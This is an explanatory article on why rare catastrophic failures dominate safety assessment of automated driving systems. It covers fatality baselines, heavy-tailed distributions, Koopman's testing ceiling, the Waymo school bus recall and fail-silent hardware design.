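# Rare catastrophic failures in automated driving and machine learning: why they dominate safety assessment

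## What safety assessment counts, and the terms it uses

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver watching the road. Much of it relies on machine learning. Neural networks, which engineers fit to recorded examples instead of writing rules, identify pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings in the sensor data. Safety assessment means establishing how often and how badly such a vehicle will hurt people, both before it goes into service and while it is in use.

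Engineers often score a perception system (the part that turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects) by the share of its judgements that are right. Even a score of 99.9% allows many mistakes over the distances used to measure road safety. On US roads, people drive roughly 100 million miles for each death. If a car averages 30 miles per hour and its perception system makes one judgement a second, the system makes 120 judgements a mile. At 99.9% accuracy, it makes a mistake about every eight miles, or 12 million mistakes over 100 million miles.

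The car can match human drivers only if nearly all of those mistakes are harmless. Many mistakes are harmless, such as when the system labels a cyclist as a pedestrian for one second or places a parked car a few inches off. But the score would be 99.9% whether all 12 million mistakes were harmless or a few hundred were lethal.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people mix up in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the actual or judged cause of an error.

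A cracked solder joint in a wheel-speed sensor is a fault, and it can stay dormant for years until vibration opens the crack. The wrong speed then stored in the brake controller's memory is an error. If the controller releases the brakes because of that value, the braking system has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because no part of the program uses the bad value or fresh data overwrites it.

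The chain also links a component to the larger system that contains it, because the component's failure is a fault in that system. When a perception system misses a pedestrian, it has failed, but for the car as a whole the miss is a fault. Another sensor or the next second's data may still correct the mistake before anyone is harmed, which is how a car can survive millions of them.

A system fails if it departs from its specification, but Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when the system meets a specification that described the job badly. This second kind of failure matters a good deal for machine learning. If a network's training data held no overturned trucks, and the network labels one as open road, the system has failed even though every part of the computer may be working as its makers intended.

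Harm usually takes circumstances as well as a failure. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm in the wrong circumstances; a car that cannot brake is a serious hazard in traffic and much less of one in an empty parking lot. *Severity* is how bad the harm is. *Risk* combines severity with probability. In the simplest form one multiplies them, and adds up the products over everything that can go wrong:

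R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

where each p is the probability of one kind of event, per mile or per hour, and each s its severity.

Multiplying probability by cost can give very different failures the same risk. A scrape that costs $100 and happens every 10,000 miles carries a risk of one cent a mile, and so does a crash that costs $1 million and happens every 100 million miles. Few people would call the two equally bad, and safety engineers generally don't treat them as equal. They sort failures into severity levels and set a maximum acceptable probability for each level, so that fewer scrapes cannot offset more deaths. Avižienis and colleagues define the two ends of such a scale by comparing the harm from a failure with the benefit of correct service. The harm is about equal to the benefit in a minor failure, and orders of magnitude greater, or beyond comparison, in a catastrophic one.

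Safety here means the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, while reliability means continuity of correct service. For example, a car that won't start on cold mornings is unreliable, but that failure doesn't make it unsafe.

### Automated driving systems and learned components

The standard vocabulary for self-driving vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The current edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system supports a driver, who has to supervise it continually. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is a Level 3, 4 or 5 system, which performs the entire driving task on a sustained basis while engaged. A Level 3 system still needs a person who will take over after an alert or an evident malfunction.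 A Level 4 system doesn't need this person within defined conditions, and a Level 5 system doesn't need one in any conditions in which humans can drive.

"The entire driving task" means the real-time operational and tactical functions that a vehicle needs in on-road traffic, a definition that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) quotes from an earlier edition. Steering and braking are operational, and choosing when to change lanes is tactical. Strategic choices, such as where to go, fall outside the task.

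The levels describe the roles that designers gave the human and the machine, not how well either performs. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver under the standard. SAE also says that the document is not a safety standard, so a "Level 4" label alone is no evidence that a car drives well.

The "defined conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 make up the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. One ADS might have an ODD of city streets in dry weather below 45 miles per hour, another of freeways between two truck depots. Any claim about how often an ADS fails applies only within its ODD, so a record of driving without failures in dry Phoenix doesn't show how often the system would fail in snow.

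Some parts of an ADS follow rules that a programmer wrote, and others are *learned components*. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from data. Engineers adjust its internal numbers until its outputs on a large set of examples match the desired ones closely enough. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so an inspector has no such rule to check. Learned components are most commonly used for perception, though some developers also train networks to predict what other road users will do or to choose the car's path.

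### Fail-silent, fail-safe and fail-operational

Since no part works forever, engineers also specify how it may fail. They have three common terms for this, each with household or transport examples.

A *fail-silent* part delivers either the correct output or no output. A digital kitchen scale is fail-silent if, when the battery gets too weak for it to weigh accurately, it blanks its display rather than showing a wrong weight.

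A *fail-safe* system goes to a harmless state after a fault. On a heavy truck, air pressure holds the spring brakes off, so if an air line splits, the springs apply the brakes and the truck stops.

A *fail-operational* system keeps performing the needed function after a fault, as an airliner does when it loses one engine and flies on to an airport.

A system can be fail-silent without being safe. A scale that goes blank when it fails is harmless because nobody's life depends on the reading. A steering controller that goes blank halfway round a bend is also fail-silent, but it may kill the passengers. In a car with no driver, silence from a function like steering is safe only if another part can take over at once.

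In writing about machine learning, a *silent failure* is a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong, as when the kitchen scale steadily and clearly shows 400 grams for 500 grams of flour. Despite the similar name, this is nearly the opposite of fail-silent. In the older literature, Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no service at all, and they call a failure that arrives without a warning an "unsignaled failure". They also point out that the warning mechanism can fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss.

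The distinction matters because most protective systems need a signal to activate. A backup computer, for example, takes over when the main one stops responding or reports a fault. If the main computer keeps sending instructions that are correctly formatted but wrong, nothing triggers the backup.

### The human baseline

Judging whether an ADS fails too often requires a benchmark, usually human driving. The most widely used figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that 39,254 people died in US traffic crashes that year over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. An earlier NHTSA projection, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024*, gave 39,345 deaths and a rate of 1.20. Researchers still use the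 projection. For example, *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues from the robotaxi company Waymo, takes its figure as the national rate. The difference is too small to matter for almost any purpose.

The count covers everyone who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public road. Pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and others outside an enclosed vehicle made up 38% of these deaths in 2024. An ADS that protected only its own passengers would not address a large share of road deaths.

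Engineers who design brakes and steering state their failure targets per hour of operation, whereas road statistics come per mile. The conversion needs only a speed:

deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour

At 30 miles per hour, a round figure for mixed driving, 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3.6 deaths per 10 million hours (the older rate of 1.20 rounds to the same result). One vehicle would have to drive at that speed day and night for about 320 years to cover the average distance per death. At 60 miles per hour, the same rate per mile becomes 7.1 deaths per 10 million hours, so an hourly rate for road deaths means little without the assumed speed.

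The table applies the same arithmetic to the less severe events in NHTSA's figures. The figures for fatal crashes and deaths are complete counts, while the other two are estimates from a sample of police reports.

| Event, US, 2024 | Count | Per 100 million miles | Miles per event | Per hour at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash, any severity | 6,180,241 | 188 | 533,000 | 5.6 in 100,000 |
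| Crash with injuries but no death | 1,676,700 | 51 | 2.0 million | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| Fatal crash | 36,297 | 1.10 | 91 million | 3.3 in 10 million |
| Death | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million | 3.6 in 10 million |

The road death rate and a hardware failure target have the same units but measure different things. The road figure counts deaths from every cause, including other people's driving, while a hardware target counts dangerous failures of one function, most of which would kill nobody. If a steering system failed dangerously 3.6 times in 10 million hours, the failure rate of that one function would numerically equal the whole death rate for human driving.

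The baseline is also still falling, so an ADS that exactly matched the drivers of 2024 would already have a higher fatality rate than current drivers. The rate was 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles in 1975. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release from November, gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025.

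The rate varies more by place than by year. In 2024 it ranged from 0.59 in Massachusetts to 1.82 in Mississippi. Crash rates also differ within a city. Scanlon and colleagues cite research on an ADS in San Francisco that was first tested in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After the company opened a commercial service, the system's driving shifted to busier districts, where the matching human rate was more than 30% above the county average. Using the county average as the benchmark throughout would have overstated the system's relative safety at first and understated it later.

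The human benchmark also depends on which drivers it includes. Crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of the deaths in 2024. Excluding those deaths but keeping the impaired drivers' miles lowers the national rate from 1.19 to about 0.83 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Statistics can't settle whether an ADS should have to beat the average driver or the average sober driver, because that is a choice about standards.

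Calculating each of these rates requires counts of both crashes and miles driven. NHTSA requires ADS operators to report crashes above certain thresholds but, as Scanlon and colleagues note, not how far their vehicles drove. Unless a company publishes its mileage, outsiders cannot work out how often its vehicles crash.

### What it means to judge a system by the tail

The miles a system drives can be ranked by the harm done on each. Almost all of them involve no harm, and the rest range from scrapes to injuries to deaths. The miles with deaths, at the far end of the ranking, are the *severity tail*. Judging a system by its tail means measuring how often such miles occur.

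Judging safety by the tail can still mean using an average, such as the fatality rate, which is deaths divided by miles. Only about one mile in 91 million involves a death, so the whole value of this average comes from events that an ordinary test drive will almost never include. A system that still kills people, but at a tenth of the human rate, does well by this measure, because the measure doesn't depend on the single worst crash or require that there be no crashes.

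Ordinary performance scores fail as a substitute for a simple arithmetical reason. Write the accuracy of the perception system from the opening example as

A = 1 − (h + f)

where h is the share of judgements that are wrong and harmless and f the share that are wrong and fatal. With 99.9% accuracy, h is about one in a thousand. For the car to match a rate of one death per 100 million miles, f can be at most one in 12 billion. Now make the system ten times deadlier and leave h alone. The accuracy falls by less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. A bigger test set would not rescue the score, either: a million judgements drawn at random from the deadlier system's driving would have less than one chance in a thousand of including even one fatal mistake.

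Counting crashes instead of perception mistakes brings the measure closer to harm, but if all crashes count equally, the measure can still improve while deaths rise. About one in 170 police-reported crashes is fatal. If a new technology had prevented a tenth of the property-damage crashes in 2024 and doubled the number of fatal crashes, the country would have had about 410,000 fewer crashes in total, a 6.6% reduction, and about 39,000 more deaths.

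All of this follows from the rarity of the deaths alone. It does not require the tail to be *heavy*, which means that extreme values become rarer more slowly than in an exponential distribution.

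## Why rare events can carry most of the risk

Rare events can dominate the total harm in two ways. With a *severity tail*, a few events may each do so much damage that together they outweigh all the others. With a *situation tail*, there may be so many different rare situations that together they are common. Writers on automated driving use "heavy tail" and "long tail" for both, although evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

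### Heavy tails and the Pareto law

Let X be the loss from one event, in dollars. In an exponential distribution, raising the loss by another $10,000 always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same factor, so very large losses soon become negligible. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, make the comparison with the exponential exact. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the ratio

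P(X > x) / e^(−μx)

has no upper bound as x increases, however small the positive number μ.

The best-known example bears the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α sets how fast large losses become rare. Doubling the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, which is 8 if α is 3 but only about 2.2 if α is 1.16.

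The worst fraction p of events are those with losses above m·p^(−1/α). Adding up their losses and dividing by the total gives their share, provided α is greater than 1:

share of total loss = p^(1−1/α)

| Worst events | Pareto, α = 1.16 | Pareto, α = 3 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 34% | 52% |
| 1% | 53% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 15% | 0.01% | 0.0015% |

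With α at 1.16, the formula reproduces Pareto's finding that the richest 20% of Italians held 80% of the property. With α at 3, the distribution is still heavy-tailed, but its worst 1% of events account for slightly less of the loss than in an exponential distribution. Its share is larger only when we count a smaller fraction of the worst events. We therefore learn little about risk from knowing that a distribution is heavy-tailed unless we also know α. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less.

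### Averages before the large events arrive

The fleet in the earlier example has, on average, a $100 scrape every 10,000 miles and a $1 million crash every 100 million miles, which together cost two cents a mile. After 10 million miles, it has had about 1,000 scrapes, and there is a 90% chance that it has had no crash. Without a crash, its observed cost is about one cent a mile, half the true cost. With one crash, the observed cost is about 11 cents a mile, so at this mileage the average is almost never close to two cents.

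Samples of Pareto losses are misleading in the same way, and how much depends on α. A sample of 1,000 events has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 0.1%. Such samples have a mean that averages 99% of the true mean if α is 3, but 61% if α is 1.16.

Financial risk managers often report *value at risk*, the loss that only a chosen fraction p of cases exceed. It gives no information about how bad those cases are. *Conditional value at risk* does, because it is the average loss within the worst fraction p. For a continuous distribution:

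CVaR = E[X | X > VaR]

Expected shortfall is the mean loss among a chosen fraction of the worst cases. For the worst 1% of Pareto-distributed losses, it is 4.6 times the overall mean if the tail index α is 3 and 53 times if α is 1.16. Estimating it takes a lot of data because only the worst cases in a sample count towards it. At the 1% level, a sample of 1,000 events provides only ten.

Conditional value at risk also applies to driving. If the worst miles are those with a fatal crash and the loss is measured in deaths, it was 1.08 on US roads in 2024, the number of deaths per fatal crash.

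### The limit on losses in one crash

That figure is close to one because a crash can kill only people in or near the vehicles involved. A Pareto distribution can have an infinite mean only because it allows losses of any size, so one with an infinite mean cannot describe the severity of ordinary crashes.

Rare events can carry most of the risk even when losses are capped. If α = 1 and the smallest loss is $100, the mean loss is infinite. Capping every loss at $100 million lowers the mean to about $1,500, but the worst 1% of events still account for 69% of it.

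Harm from crashes can be just as concentrated without a Pareto law. Only about one police-reported crash in 170 is fatal, but if one death counts as much as 1,000 crashes without a death, fatal crashes account for 86% of the harm. If it counts as much as 100, they account for 39%. Choosing the weight is a value judgement, but for most weights that people would accept, a small share of crashes accounts for much of the risk.

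The limit also applies only to a single crash. A software fault shared by thousands of vehicles could cause harm in many places at once, so the severity distribution for a fleet has a longer tail than the one for a single car.

### Koopman's ceiling on testing

Developers often improve a self-driving system by driving it until it fails, fixing the failure and driving on. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way. A surprise here is a situation that the developers didn't foresee and that the system may handle badly.

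In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets a surprise every 1,000 miles on average. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 miles on average. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Engineers drive a million miles in each world and permanently fix every kind of surprise the first time they meet it. If surprises arrive at random, a kind that occurs λ times per mile on average has probability e^(−λT) of not occurring in T miles.

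| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Meetings expected per kind in a million miles | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds found and fixed | 100 | 995 |
| Share of original surprise rate left | 0.005% | 99% |
| Miles per surprise afterwards | 22 million | 1,010 |

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, the engineers make ten times as many fixes but barely lower the surprise rate. To cut it to a tenth, they would have to drive 230 million miles and fix 90,000 kinds. This example is a scaled-down version of one in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman's (2018) slides for a NASA workshop. He used the same numbers of kinds but made each kind a thousand times rarer and the test a thousand times longer. In his hard case, a billion miles of testing raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

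Real roads presumably have both common and very rare kinds of surprises, and this mixture explains why Koopman speaks of a ceiling. If each kind accounts for half of the surprises at the start, the overall rate of surprises falls to 50.1% of its starting value in the first half-million miles, but only to 49.5% in the next half-million. A developer who extrapolated from the early progress would greatly overestimate later improvement.

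This argument assumes that surprises can be dangerous, but not that any of them is especially harmful. If a car met one surprise per 1,000 miles and one surprise in 84,000 killed someone, it would match the 2024 US death rate. A system that slows down or stops safely when it meets something unfamiliar could therefore tolerate a very long situation tail. Koopman similarly concludes that cars must cope with novelty and be able to detect when they have met it.

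### Estimating the rate of unseen kinds

A developer can't list the surprises that its cars have yet to meet, but it can estimate how often new ones will occur. Suppose a fleet logs n surprises and sorts them into kinds, and n₁ of the kinds appear in the log exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is

probability that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ n₁/n

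To see why it works, we can imagine that any one surprise in the log had come last. It would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of n₁ of the n surprises.

In the worked example, each fleet would log about 1,000 surprises over a million miles. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of those surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. In the world with 100 kinds, most kinds would appear about ten times and the log would almost never contain a kind met only once, so the estimate is close to zero. Both estimates agree with the true values in the table.

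The estimate works only if engineers keep logging each kind of surprise after they have fixed it. Otherwise, every kind will appear to have occurred just once. The result also depends on how finely they sort surprises into kinds. If a pedestrian in a chicken costume and one in a bear costume count as separate kinds, more kinds will have a single entry. The estimate covers only surprises that somebody noticed, and a harmless one counts as much as a lethal one.

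The estimate also doesn't show how quickly further driving will help. A rate of one new kind per million miles could come from ten kinds that each occur once per 10 million miles, or from 10,000 that each occur once per 10 billion. Another 50 million miles of finding and fixing would remove over 99% of the surprises in the first case and about 0.5% in the second.

### How heavy the situation tail is

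Koopman's 2018 slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the frequencies in his example are assumed. He was still cautious in a 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he wrote that the tail "might be" too heavy for developers to catch enough rare events. He did say that companies have found too many edge cases to catch them all, but that is a judgement about the industry's experience, and he gives no count of situations to support it.

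Measuring the tail would require a log of the surprises a large fleet encountered, including repeats, sorted by type. The driving-technology company Mobileye may have the data to build one. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a Mobileye database of millions of hours of driving in which software scores each clip for rarity. They also say that rare events together dominate the safety risk, but they don't publish the counts needed to test this.

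Researchers in other fields have been too quick to find heavy tails. Nair and colleagues describe how early studies used intuitive but flawed statistics and later ones overturned some of the results, including claims about the structure of the internet and of the power grid. Better statistics can't remove the problem entirely. Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate*, proved that no finite sample can reliably distinguish heavy-tailed from light-tailed distributions without assumptions about their shape. In the proof, they hide heavy-tailed pieces in small, scattered parts of a light-tailed distribution, where a sample will probably miss them. If the distribution is smooth enough and its density only decreases, a manageable number of samples is enough. The theorem concerns continuous quantities, so it applies to types of traffic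 situation only by analogy, but the difficulty is similar because a billion miles of data give little information about types that occur once per trillion miles.

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) assume a long tail and derive mathematically how much it would slow learning. They analyse a small neural network trained on artificial data. One common type of input makes up 90% of the examples. It has two equally correct answers, much as a driver may properly pass an obstacle on either side, and each example shows one of them at random. The other 10% consists of many rare inputs, each with a single correct answer. Their frequencies follow a Zipf law, in which the input of rank r occurs in proportion to r^(−β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail.

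Training adjusts the network slightly after each example. If a rare input makes up a fraction p of the data, its examples all push the relevant setting in the same direction, and after T examples their combined push is proportional to pT. The random answers to the common input push the setting back and forth. These pushes mostly cancel, but they leave noise that grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The network learns the rare input reliably only when the signal is at least as large as the noise:

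pT ≳ √(T/d), and therefore T ≳ 1/(d·p²)

An input that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data, which is related to what other researchers call the "curse of rarity". Across the whole tail, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). Halving the error takes 16 times as much data when β is 2 (an exponent of −1/4) and 1,024 times as much when β is 1.25 (an exponent of −1/10).

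Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that the second value matches the slow improvement they report for large language models. But a value of β that fits language may not fit driving, and they show only what would happen if driving has a heavy tail. They also assume that the correct answer for each rare input is arbitrary, so learning one doesn't help the network with the next. Whether real situations are like that is perhaps the most important open question in the argument.

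### Generalising from one kind to another

Suppose that in the world with 100,000 kinds, each fix also covers 99 similar kinds. The kinds then behave like 1,000 groups, each of which the car meets once per million miles, so after a million miles 37% of the surprise rate is left instead of 99%. If each fix covers 1,000 kinds, there are only 100 groups, and the hard case becomes the easy one. The effective number of kinds therefore depends on how broadly the learner generalizes from each fix, as well as on what the road presents.

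Several rare failures can share one cause. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Better examples of yellow clothing might fix two seemingly separate edge cases, a child in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest.

Mobileye has built a tool called Meteor to look for such shared causes. An AI agent examines a failure, proposes an explanation in words and searches the database for other scenes that fit. In one of the company's examples, the agent hypothesised that a network underrated pedestrians whose head, torso and legs were not all visible, then searched for people in draped clothing and people whose feet were hidden by the hood of a car. If the network also does badly on the scenes it finds, the agent sends them back for training.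 This can correct a weakness that ordinary training neglects. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain, training usually minimises the average error, so a rare scene such as a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic barely affects training, even if the system fails on it every time.

Some researchers conclude that the set of rare driving situations is huge but "enumerable". Koopman thinks the number of edge cases is, for practical purposes, infinite, because ordinary things combine in ways that change what a driver should do. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if necessary, and then go. If the person is a road worker holding up a portable stop sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. A network can recognize pedestrians, poles and stop signs correctly and still fail to distinguish these two situations.

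Mobileye and Koopman disagree less than they seem to. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Meteor as a search for recurring failures and leaves aside "black swan" events, which are combinations of conditions too unusual to train against. The failures Mobileye hopes to enumerate therefore exclude some of those that worry Koopman, and neither side has shown how much of the risk comes from the excluded failures. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the answer, since its posts promote its own tools.

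Human drivers reach the present death rate without having practised every rare situation. Koopman notes that they eventually meet things they have never seen, sense that something is wrong, slow down and muddle through. He doubts that machine learning can do the same reliably, and robotaxi companies currently have remote staff who help when a car's software has low confidence.

### When a fix does not hold: Waymo and school buses

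Koopman's worked example favors developers by assuming that every fix works. If only half of them did, and developers could retry a failed fix only after encountering the same kind of surprise again, the easy world with 100 kinds would have about 0.7% of its surprises left after a million miles, roughly 150 times as many as with perfect fixes. The hard world would hardly change, since developers would never have encountered most of its kinds and so couldn't have tried to fix them.

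Waymo's school bus recall is a prominent recent case of fixes falling short. From September 2025, its robotaxis passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and in Austin, Texas, that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release that August had changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. As a result, the software could misclassify a car that was yielding to a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

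Waymo said at the time that it believed its software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district had already complained that five violations occurred after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, all after the update had reached every car. These brought the district's count for the school year to 24.

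School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes how the district also tried to help in early December, through a four-hour session in a parking lot with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo called the session data collection. More violations followed, the first within days, possibly before Waymo could have updated its cars with anything it learned there. The violations are therefore weak evidence that retraining on the new data failed, but stronger evidence that the November update was incomplete.

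One reason may be that "passing a school bus" covers several different failures. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that Waymo's explanation doesn't cover the many videos in which cars didn't visibly stop or even slow down. The January 12 case had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the car did stop and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on, which a correction to the prediction software would not have prevented.

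Koopman speculates that Waymo has moved towards end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions, and that this makes unwanted behaviour harder to train away. Waymo's recall report neither confirms nor rules this out.

The case is weak evidence for a long tail of rare situations, because stopped school buses are common in a city whose school district runs 519 of them. But it is evidence against another assumption of the worked example, that the list of unsolved kinds of situation only gets shorter. According to Waymo, the August software release created the problem, so the miles its cars had driven on older software gave no protection against it.

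Comparisons with human drivers are rough. The Austin district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, and about 98% of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Koopman compares 24 violations among roughly 200 Waymo cars with violations by about one in a hundred human drivers. But a robotaxi may drive much further in a day than a private car and meet more buses, so a fair comparison would need violations per bus encountered.

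Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports at least one more incident, on March 25, 2026. In November NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Its later changes may well have worked, but those months include the summer holidays, and illegally passing a bus without a camera is unlikely to lead to a citation.

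## How mechanical and electronic parts fail, and how designers make failure detectable

Parts can also break, although Waymo's account of the school bus violations didn't involve a broken part. Engineers have long experience of predicting how often parts will fail and of making those failures detectable.

Many mechanical parts fail by delivering a wrong output instead of none, so they aren't fail-silent, although people who contrast machinery with neural networks sometimes describe them that way. A seized brake caliper keeps pressing the pads against the disc after the driver lifts off the pedal, and a sticking throttle keeps feeding the engine. Many mechanical parts do give warning before they fail. Brake pads thin over tens of thousands of miles, and some carry a metal tab that squeals against the disc when little material remains. A worn wheel bearing growls. Other parts give no warning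 that a driver would notice. A steering joint with a fatigue crack, for example, works normally until it snaps.

Electronic parts aren't fail-silent by default either. A processor with a damaged memory cell can keep sending well-formed but wrong instructions. *Constructing Fail-Controlled Nodes for Distributed Systems* (Brasileiro, 1995) starts from the observation that off-the-shelf processors can fail in arbitrary ways. Designers who want a fail-silent unit therefore have to build it from parts that aren't fail-silent themselves.

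### Failure rates and the bathtub curve

The *failure rate* at a given age is the fraction of the surviving parts that fail per hour. If it is a constant λ, the chance that a part survives for t hours is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

A part with a constant failure rate is as likely to fail in its tenth year, if it survives that long, as in its first. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and 800 hours of driving a year, that chance is 0.8% each year. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, where λ is the failure rate, which gives 125 years of driving. The constant rate applies only until wear sets in, so the part shouldn't be expected to last 125 years.

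Wear makes the rate rise. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US government's measurement laboratory, gives the example of a car fuel pump whose lifetime follows a Weibull distribution. The share of pumps that have failed by age t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^β)

with η at 8,000 hours and β at 1.5. When β is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when β is above 1, it rises with age. At 800 hours a year, about 30% of these pumps fail within five years. A new pump has a 3% chance of failing in its first year, but one that has survived four years has nearly a 10% chance of failing in its fifth.

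Many products also have a high failure rate when new, because some units leave the factory with defects. The rate falls quickly, typically over weeks or a few months, then stays roughly level for most of the product's life and climbs again as materials wear out. Plotted over time, it looks like a bathtub seen from the side, and NIST describes this *bathtub curve* as typical of most products.

Aircraft data suggest that few parts follow the bathtub curve. In 1978 the United Airlines engineers Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap sorted aircraft items into six patterns of failure by age. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* reports that 4% of the items followed the bathtub curve, while 68% had a high early failure rate that then levelled off. In total, 11% fitted one of the three patterns in which failure becomes more likely with age. *Failure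 probability curves*, from the lubrication engineers' society STLE, reports nearly the same percentages for Swedish aircraft data from 1973. When a part does not become more likely to fail with age, replacing it on schedule gains little, and may do harm if new parts have a high early failure rate.

Airliner parts from the 1960s may be a poor guide to modern cars, but better failure curves are hard to find. The chip maker Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* notes that manufacturers rarely have enough early and late failure data to fit a real bathtub curve to a product. Safety calculations for electronics therefore usually assume the flat part of the curve, where the failure rate is constant. This is convenient because constant rates can be added up across hundreds of components, but the assumption may eventually stop holding as the car ages.

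### Inside a fail-silent unit

The idea of fail-silence comes from research on networks of computers, or *nodes*, that have to keep working when one of them breaks. A fail-silent node has to catch its own failures, and Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues (1996), in *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems*, describe how ordinary processors inside it can check each other. The usual method is to do the work twice. In a steering controller with two processors, using invented numbers, it might go like this:

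1. Both processors receive the same reading of the steering wheel's position.
2. Each one separately calculates the angle for the road wheels. One gets 4.0 degrees and the other 4.1.
3. A comparator subtracts one result from the other. The difference is within a tolerance of 0.3 degrees, so the command goes to the steering motor.
4. A memory cell in one processor fails, and its next result is 12 degrees. The difference is now far outside the tolerance, and it still is 10 milliseconds later, in the next cycle.
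5. The comparator cuts the unit off from the motor, and the unit sends nothing more until a mechanic repairs it.

The comparator cannot determine which result is wrong, so it has to reject both. Designers make the system wait for a second mismatch so that a brief electrical disturbance doesn't shut it down, but the car keeps moving during the wait. At 60 miles per hour, it travels nearly two feet in 20 milliseconds. Setting the tolerance involves a similar compromise, since a tight one causes needless shutdowns and a loose one lets small errors through.

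If two healthy processors in a node handle the same messages in different orders, they can reach different answers, and the node will shut down even though nothing has failed. Much of Brasileiro's thesis concerns ways to prevent this without slowing the node too much. In one early fault-tolerant computer, managing the duplicate processors took up to 80% of the computing capacity.

Car parts suppliers adopted the same layout. *Fail-silent node architecture* (Disser, Degoul and Tracht, 2006), a patent application from the supplier Delphi, describes a node with two controllers, at least one of which monitors the other's output.

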